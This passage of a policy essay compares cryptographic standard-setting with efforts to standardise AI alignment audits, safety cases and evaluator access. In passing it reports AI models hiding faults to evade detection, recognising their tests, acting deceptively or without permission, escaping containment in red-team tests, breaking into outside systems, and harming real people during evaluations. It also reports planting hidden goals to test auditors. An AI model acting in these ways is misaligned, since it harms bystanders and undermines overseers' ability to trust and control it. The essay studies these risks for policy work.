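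Cryptographic estimates also vary widely. The estimates of the work needed to attack Kyber-512 differ by a factor of about a billion, and METR's by a factor of about 24. But even the lowest estimate for Kyber-512 is far more work than anyone could do. METR's range runs from little more than a working day to almost seven working weeks, and a developer might want very different precautions at each end.

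METR also found some reassurance in the cheating, because the faults were easy to see and OpenAI had detected and reported others, which suggests that worse tendencies would come to light too. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to evade detection. Years without a successful attack are modest evidence that a cipher is strong, but a clean audit of an AI system could mean either that the system is safer or that it hides its faults better.

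### The safety case

A safety case may be the easiest of the three to start writing, because it can draw on any kind of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) took the idea from safety-critical industries and proposed that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic follows the UK AI Safety Institute in defining a safety case as a valid and comprehensible argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible, and would ideally like a limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expects a full safety case to run to hundreds of pages.

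OpenAI has turned part of this into a procedure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, lists the main steps:

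1. The training team writes the argument, covering training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team replies.
3. Senior leaders review both, and any one of them can stop the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alert in time.
5. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument.

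An outside inspector could check most of this, including whether the dissenting report exists and, from the logs, whether staff answered the alerts. Some of the technical claims are testable too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain other models during training. A successful escape would refute the containment argument much as a published attack refutes a claim about a cipher.

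The argument's other premises are weaker, and there can be many of them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a slightly superhuman system that is trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, and then used for AI research inside a company. The paper's conclusion depends on several premises, including that a system which performs well in debate is mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. No current audit can establish the first two for a system that recognises its tests.

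In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineering researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have produced, and want alignment work to draw more on their field's established methods. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. An argument about one model may therefore not carry over to its successor, whereas engineers can reuse the analysis of AES in every product that contains it. For now, a standards body could specify the form of a safety case and the procedure for reviewing it, but it would have no agreed way to decide when the evidence is good enough.

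### Whether to wait

The last row of the checklist is empty for all three candidates. Two developers can train their models by different rules without any connection failing, so an alignment standard would not spread the way a TLS cipher does. Competition may even discourage adoption, since a developer that holds back can lose ground. OpenAI has used this as an argument for common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted digest, reports that the company wants every developer to show that its safeguards work before pushing a model past agreed limits, with monitorability as the first check. The proposal does not specify the threshold.

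One view is that standards should wait until someone can fill in such blanks with a definition that outsiders can attack and a quantity they can measure. Cryptography improved because people could prove each other wrong. Critics can't refute a claim as vague as "this model is well aligned", so no one can publish a paper by breaking it. A premature standard could also do harm. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro within a year, but a formal standard built on it would probably still be in force. Once a pass mark exists, developers will train towards it, and the August study suggests that AI agents could do much of that work in a few days. Buyers would then rely on a certificate that shows little more than a developer's skill at passing, as GPRS customers relied on a 64-bit key that gave 40 bits of security. Requirements are also hard to correct once people have built on them,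 as NIST found with SHA-3.

NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG without being able to rule out a trapdoor, which also supports this view. An auditor who can't distinguish an aligned model from one that conceals its goals is in a similar position.

The opposing view is that other industries protect people without waiting for proofs. US regulators approve drugs mainly on the results of controlled trials, with the measure of success fixed in advance. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than fifty years without an agreed explanation of how it works. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. For software, the industry relies instead on a process standard,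 DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, including tracing every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

Even in cryptography, a standard came before a formal definition of security. NBS published DES in 1977, and cryptographers worked out the coin-toss definition of a secure block cipher only in the 1980s. Meeting every requirement doesn't guarantee success either. Rainbow and SIKE both supplied what NIST asked for and were still broken after more than four years in its contest. Meanwhile, developers are training powerful models under rules they write themselves. Anthropic fixed an error that had exposed its models' reasoning to the reward function, then found another. If a standard had required an automatic scan for such errors, Anthropic would probably have caught both earlier, without anyone having to define alignment.

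I think the second view is right about procedures and the first about certificates. Drug trials and flight tests work partly because blood pressure and wings don't behave differently in order to pass. A test loses much of its value when the product can do that. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected the laboratory emissions test and cut pollution while it ran. This came to light in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust on the road. The counterpart for AI systems is to monitor them in real use and report what goes wrong. Aviation also depends on incident reports, but its process still failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

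DES is an imperfect precedent for standardising alignment methods. Outsiders had no formal definition of its security, but they could count its possible keys, and Diffie and Hellman needed little more than that to criticise it. Alignment methods do not yet have a comparable number that outsiders could use to judge them.

A standard could still use audit failures, which are informative even when the test is imperfect. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. A standards body could therefore require a set of audits and require developers to hold back any model that fails, without certifying that the models that pass are aligned. It would have to forbid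 developers from simply training a model until the failure disappears from the test, which would be difficult to enforce because repairing a fault and hiding it can look the same from outside.

Audits need something like the weakened schemes that NIST asked for. Developers can train a small model to have a secret goal and test whether auditors find it. Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025, and three of four teams found the goal. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data, which outside auditors often lack too. Repeating the exercise with larger models and better-hidden goals would show how much harder audits become. It would also let people compare auditing methods on problems with known answers, though it would not give a security level in bits.

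## Which institutions do this work for AI, and what is missing

An audit protects the public only if someone outside the company can run it, publish the result and make the developer act on it. In cryptography, NIST, the IETF, 3GPP and the accredited laboratories divide those jobs. Many bodies now do similar work for AI, but by early December 2026 none had taken an alignment method through all eight steps from requirement to retirement.

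| Step | Who does it for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | EU legislators, a centre at NIST, and US developers for themselves | No agreed test of whether a model has failed |
| Candidates | Each developer, for its own models | Nobody collects competing methods |
| Public attack | Government institutes and non-profit evaluators | Developers control most of the access |
| Choice | Each developer | No common choice |
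| Specification | European and international committees | Mostly company procedures |
| Testing | Evaluators, and auditors whom developers hire | No recognised accreditation for testing frontier models |
| Compulsion | The EU's AI Office and some US states | US federal commitments are voluntary |
| Retirement | Nobody | No end dates |

### Who writes the requirements

The closest thing to a security definition for AI behaviour comes from a small centre inside NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On October 16, CAISSI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of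 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. If an attacker hijacks an agent with a planted instruction, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. Like the coin-toss game for block ciphers, this definition separates one kind of failure from others that look similar. But unlike a recovered key, which nobody can dispute, a "significant" action is a matter of judgment, and two examiners could read the same log and disagree.

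The NSA's name is on the document, though it did not always appear on the NIST work the agency contributed to before 2014. Members of an industry consortium commented on the text, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In late November, CAISSI also asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

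US developers are writing most of the other requirements themselves. On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a one-page document with four layers of checks: internal controls on models, an internal team that verifies them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that reviews the audits.

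On December 3, the administration and the companies agreed on dates for these checks. Each company is to hire its external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards, which the companies will write, in place by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. So the auditors may start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist.

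The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Commitment 8 of the code requires them to allocate four responsibilities for managing risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

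Even this one commitment needed a whole report on how to interpret it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a checklist for developers, came out in late October, almost three months after the Commission gained the power to fine them.

### Who attacks, and with whose permission

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release and that several other countries' institutes use its free testing software, Inspect. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the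 institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

By mid-October it was testing Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked whether the access would last and said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Before the reversal, US policy had required White House approval, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

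Testing AI can also hurt bystanders, which cryptanalysis almost never does. In August the institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and changed how it designs the tests. It resumed most of the work around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An open contest that let anyone run powerful agents would need the same precautions for every entrant.

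CAISI is in a weaker position. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months in the job. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. A second NIST programme compares models on hidden test data, so developers can't train on the answers. According to Bennet's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026), its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety. But the programme measures how well models perform, which is little evidence of whether they are aligned.

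The developers have let some outsiders in. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators, meaning outside researchers with roughly the access an employee has, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can inspect by testing a finished model, and that a model can do harm inside the company long before release. In July, for example, agents running in one of OpenAI's evaluations broke into Hugging Face. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument applies to any tester.

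Anthropic started in October with six researchers from METR. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (for example SecureBio) | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must agree |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed |
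| Highest (METR only, so far) | Close to an employee's | Anthropic can't block a report, but can ask for narrow redactions |

The redactions cover customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can dispute them publicly. That is a better arrangement than NIST had with the NSA before 2013, when some of the NSA's advice was never made public.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge, though it may satisfy the White House accord.

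Critics doubt that any of this amounts to a check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, accepts that the access is real but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners.

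Gyges wrote before Anthropic released its terms. The right to publish in those terms addresses part of the complaint, but the rest still applies. METR can examine Anthropic's training only for as long as Anthropic allows it, whereas anyone could download Rijndael's specification and look for an attack without asking its designers.

### Choosing and specifying

For alignment, the eight-step sequence stops at choosing a method. No standards body has compared alignment methods and picked one, so the committees that write AI standards have mostly focused on how companies organise their work.

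ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, share an AI subcommittee called SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and describes the policies, roles and reviews a company should have for managing its AI work. Auditors can certify a company against it, and another standard from 2025 covers the auditors. A company could hold this certificate and still release a badly aligned model, because the certificate covers the company's management system rather than its models.

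In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write standards for the AI Act. The committee is also supposed to consider adopting SC 42's work, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. Campaigners questioned this, since academics and civil society have less of a voice at ISO. The European Commission (2025) replied that the standards must fully cover the Act's requirements.

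A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, gets a presumption of conformity, so regulators assume it meets the matching part of the law. The Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The first, EN 18286:2026, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to the 19th. That is 41 months after the request, four more than NIST took to go from its call for AES candidates to selecting Rijndael.

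Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that EN 18286 covers a provider's quality management system. According to Euronews (2025), Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told campaigners that standards bodies tend to focus on process, and that a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU rules, won't guarantee that an AI system is unbiased.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legislators cited late standards and late national authorities as reasons, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the remaining standards are still missing.

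JTC 21 has been trying to catch up. In late 2025 its members saw a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments on drafts, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). People outside the committee can make it change the text during the comment stage, so shortening that stage saves time but reduces the influence of those who have the least elsewhere in the process.

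### Testing and compulsion

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely an AI agent acts, even for a task like booking a flight. Testers used to check only whether the agent had booked the right flight, but they need to read every step it took, because it can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct booking.

Auditors will nevertheless start certifying something in 2027, since the accord requires each signatory to hire an auditor. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The firm also notes that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but didn't might be open to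 similar action, though nobody has tested that.

Some US states have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, and lawmakers in California and Illinois have considered independent audits. Such audits will add little if the auditor can only check whether a developer follows its own framework.

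The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. On August 29 the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the EU AI Act allows the office to request access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so.

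No news up to early December reports that the office has gone that far, but it formally has the power to require what the British institute has to request.

Britain plans to require AI incident reporting before it requires testing. The government wants to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

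### Protection against capture

Companies employ most of the people who write 3GPP and IETF standards, so a committee made up mostly of industry staff isn't necessarily captured by industry. Outsiders can read IETF drafts as they appear and try to break 3GPP's published ciphers, and companies that buy network equipment sit on the same committees as those that sell it.

JTC 21 has less of that protection. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, according to Euronews. That share would not be unusual at 3GPP. The secrecy is more worrying, because the public can't see who sits on JTC 21 or read its agendas and minutes, although harmonised standards form part of EU law. X9's drafts were also closed, which gave the NSA cover when it introduced Dual EC. After a complaint about JTC 21's secrecy,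 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on November 27 to make sure that the standards organisations become more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European Commission has proposed a general reform that may help, with stronger transparency duties and free access to standards written under EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree.

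In the United States the pressure comes from government as well as industry. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear the administration could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Because the reports are now unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered one.

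### Whether the AES contest transfers

In *The AES Project*, Berson (2020) asked whether the AES contest held lessons for nuclear command systems, most likely for a new hotline between governments. Berson, a former president of the cryptographers' professional association, credits the success of AES to a clear vision of the result, explicit requirements, trust among the participants, and a community that already existed.

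He was cautious about carrying these over. Governments may regard each other's hotlines as fair targets for spying, so he asked whether they could resist subverting the process while it was going on. Cryptographers could work together easily enough, but soldiers and officials from rival states would have to join them. He also thought that a hotline probably needed no new cryptography, which would make a cipher contest unnecessary.

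Alignment has the community for a competition, although many of the people who understand frontier training work for the companies that would enter. It lacks the requirements because it has no definition that outsiders can attack. Trust is harder to judge. Berson recounts that some NSA staff badly wanted to enter a cipher for AES, but the agency's leaders refused because the NSA was advising NIST on the evaluation. An AI developer would have the conflict of interest that the NSA avoided if it entered its own method while helping to write the criteria.

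A contest to find "the best alignment method" would therefore probably fail. A narrower one, for methods that detect hidden goals, has a better chance, because organisers can plant the goals, as Anthropic did in its 2025 audit exercise, and so know the right answers:

1. The organisers train small open models, some with planted goals, and keep a second set secret.
2. Entrants submit working code and a numerical claim: the share of planted goals their method finds, its false alarms and its computing cost.
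3. Paid attackers train models to evade each method, and publish what works.
4. Embedded evaluators run the surviving methods on the largest closed models.
5. The organisers select two methods that rely on different evidence, such as a model's written reasoning and its internal computations.

The attackers need pay because, unlike cryptanalysts, they need more than a published description to work from. At the first AES conference, Richard Schroeppel broke a cipher called MAGENTA while its designers were presenting it, using only its description. Someone attacking an alignment method needs models and computing time, and may need the goodwill of a company that would rather not see the attack published.

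Money is a constraint. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, matching IBM's 17 person-years on DES for each of five finalists would cost about $25 million, or two and a half years of CAISSI's entire budget. AI agents could carry out some of the attacks more cheaply, as Anthropic's work on HAWK suggests, but the organisers would have to use agents from several developers so that no company's model judged that company's method.

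The main technical objection is that planted goals may not resemble ones that arise by accident. A method could win by detecting traces of the planting, then miss accidental goals. Organisers could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by planting goals in many ways and keeping some of them out of the public set. Even so, a method that often misses planted goals would probably also do poorly at finding accidental ones.

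### Reviewers, testers and end dates

A review panel like the CFRG's would cost much less than a contest. A similar panel for AI could review safety cases, which developers now review internally. OpenAI's procedure requires a dissenting report, but nothing obliges the company to publish it. The panel could publish a second one, listing the claims it could verify and those it had to take on trust.

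The AI Act provides for a similar body, a scientific panel of independent experts who can warn the AI Office about risks from a model. Unlike the CFRG's reviewers, the panel advises a regulator, so its warnings can lead to enforcement.

Panel members would need rules on conflicts of interest. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) are a reasonable start. Under them, evaluators need expertise in how evaluations go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they assess. Gyges's objection suggests adding a rule on personal ties, like the one accountants have.

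Accreditation raises the question of who audits the AI auditors, which Desai (2026) put to the accord in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that, in Britain, the AI Security Institute help set the requirements and the national accreditation service, UKAS, certify firms that meet them.

A test can be credible even if the developer pays for it. Makers of cryptographic modules pay for theirs, but NIST writes the standard and government reviewers read every laboratory's report. Under the accord, the developer hires the auditor, writes the minimum standards and reviews the findings through its own board.

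An accrediting body could also test auditing firms by giving each one a dozen models, some with planted faults, and publishing how many faults it found. This would apply the idea behind NIST's known-answer tests to the auditors, and a buyer could compare two firms' scores without understanding how either firm works. UKAS would need the AI Security Institute, or someone with similar skills, to make the models.

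Some work doesn't need a new body. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has suggested that the Commission use its right to write common specifications where JTC 21's standards leave out safety or fundamental rights. It also suggested a benchmarking institute to set more substantive tests. Both proposals would move decisions from a closed committee to public officials, though officials face lobbying too.

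SP 800-131A sets end dates for cryptographic algorithms, but no AI body yet does the same for alignment standards. Under a workable rule, a certificate might lapse on a fixed date, after a new training run, or when someone publishes a method of evading the test, whichever comes first. The fixed date matters most because it takes effect without anyone having to win an argument. NIST could have stopped relying on DES sooner if the 1977 standard had included an end date.

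### Closed models and competing states

Every design above depends on access to closed models. A contest can run its early rounds on open models, and in the August study of automated researchers, the repairs carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Those models are still some way short of the frontier, and a larger model may recognise tests that a small one doesn't, so the last round has to take place inside the companies.

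The developers could refuse, and in the United States no federal rule would stop them. But they have reasons to agree, including wanting to show that a rival's methods are worse. Cipher designers had that motive too, but publishing a cipher didn't give away a product, while publishing training details might. One compromise is to let evaluators publish their conclusions and withhold agreed categories of detail, as long as someone other than the developer can check that each redaction belongs in its category.

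States are harder to bring in because their intelligence agencies want models that can break into adversaries' computers, and may not want the public to know exactly what those models can do. The NSA helped write the October incident practices while keeping its intelligence mission. The practices may still be good, since NSA advice strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis. But by 2026 the White House had already used access to models to put pressure on an ally's testers, which is a discouraging answer to Berson's question about temptation.

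One protection is to have two jurisdictions test separately against criteria that both have published. Neither could weaken the process alone without producing results the other couldn't reproduce. Britain and the EU are the obvious candidates, because the British institute has the experience and the AI Office has the legal powers. They would still depend on American companies continuing to sell in Europe. Chinese developers would need to take part eventually, and standards from a joint British-EU effort might meet the same distrust that Simon and Speck met at ISO.

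### Speed

Slow procedures were tolerable for ciphers because the best attacks usually improve by small steps and a cipher doesn't change after publication. AI systems change constantly. Recent estimates, including one by the AI Security Institute, have the length of task that AI systems can complete doubling about every four months. If that continued, the following growth would take place while each procedure ran:

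| Procedure | Duration | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum comment period for a FIPS | 90 days | 1.7 times |
| AES, from call to standard | 4 years 2 months | About 5,800 times |
| Average European standard under the Commission's proposal | 4 years | About 4,100 times |
| Average European standard now | 6 years | About 260,000 times |
| SHA-3, from call to standard | 7 years 9 months | About 10 million times |

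The large figures aren't forecasts, since few people expect the trend to hold for eight years. If it continued from METR's cautious estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, then by the end of a contest as long as the one for AES, models could do tasks that take a person about 33 working years. Evidence gathered about models at the start of the contest would probably be of little use for judging models at the end.

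One response is to commission the text from a small group of experts, as 3GPP did with KASUMI. Such a group could probably take only months to write a standard on keeping graders away from a model's reasoning. It would have to publish everything immediately, so that outsiders could catch a weakness like GEA-1's early.

Another option is to split each standard by how fast its parts go out of date, much as Sullivan wants to separate cryptographic mechanisms from the protocols that use them. One document would set out the duties that depend little on a model's ability, such as who may stop a training run, what an evaluator may see and when a developer must report an incident. A separate set of tests would change every few months, with comment periods closer to the 30 days NIST allows for a Special Publication. A certificate would name the version of the tests and lapse when the next one came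 out.

Replacing the tests every four months would leave less time to find the many mistakes in each set. OpenAI's reviewers found serious faults in two successive coding benchmarks, even though a computer can check the answers. A bad test does less harm in four months than in ten years, but somebody must have the authority and the money to replace it on time. At present CAISI has neither, the British institute has some of the money, and the AI Office has the authority but has not yet shown that it can act that quickly.
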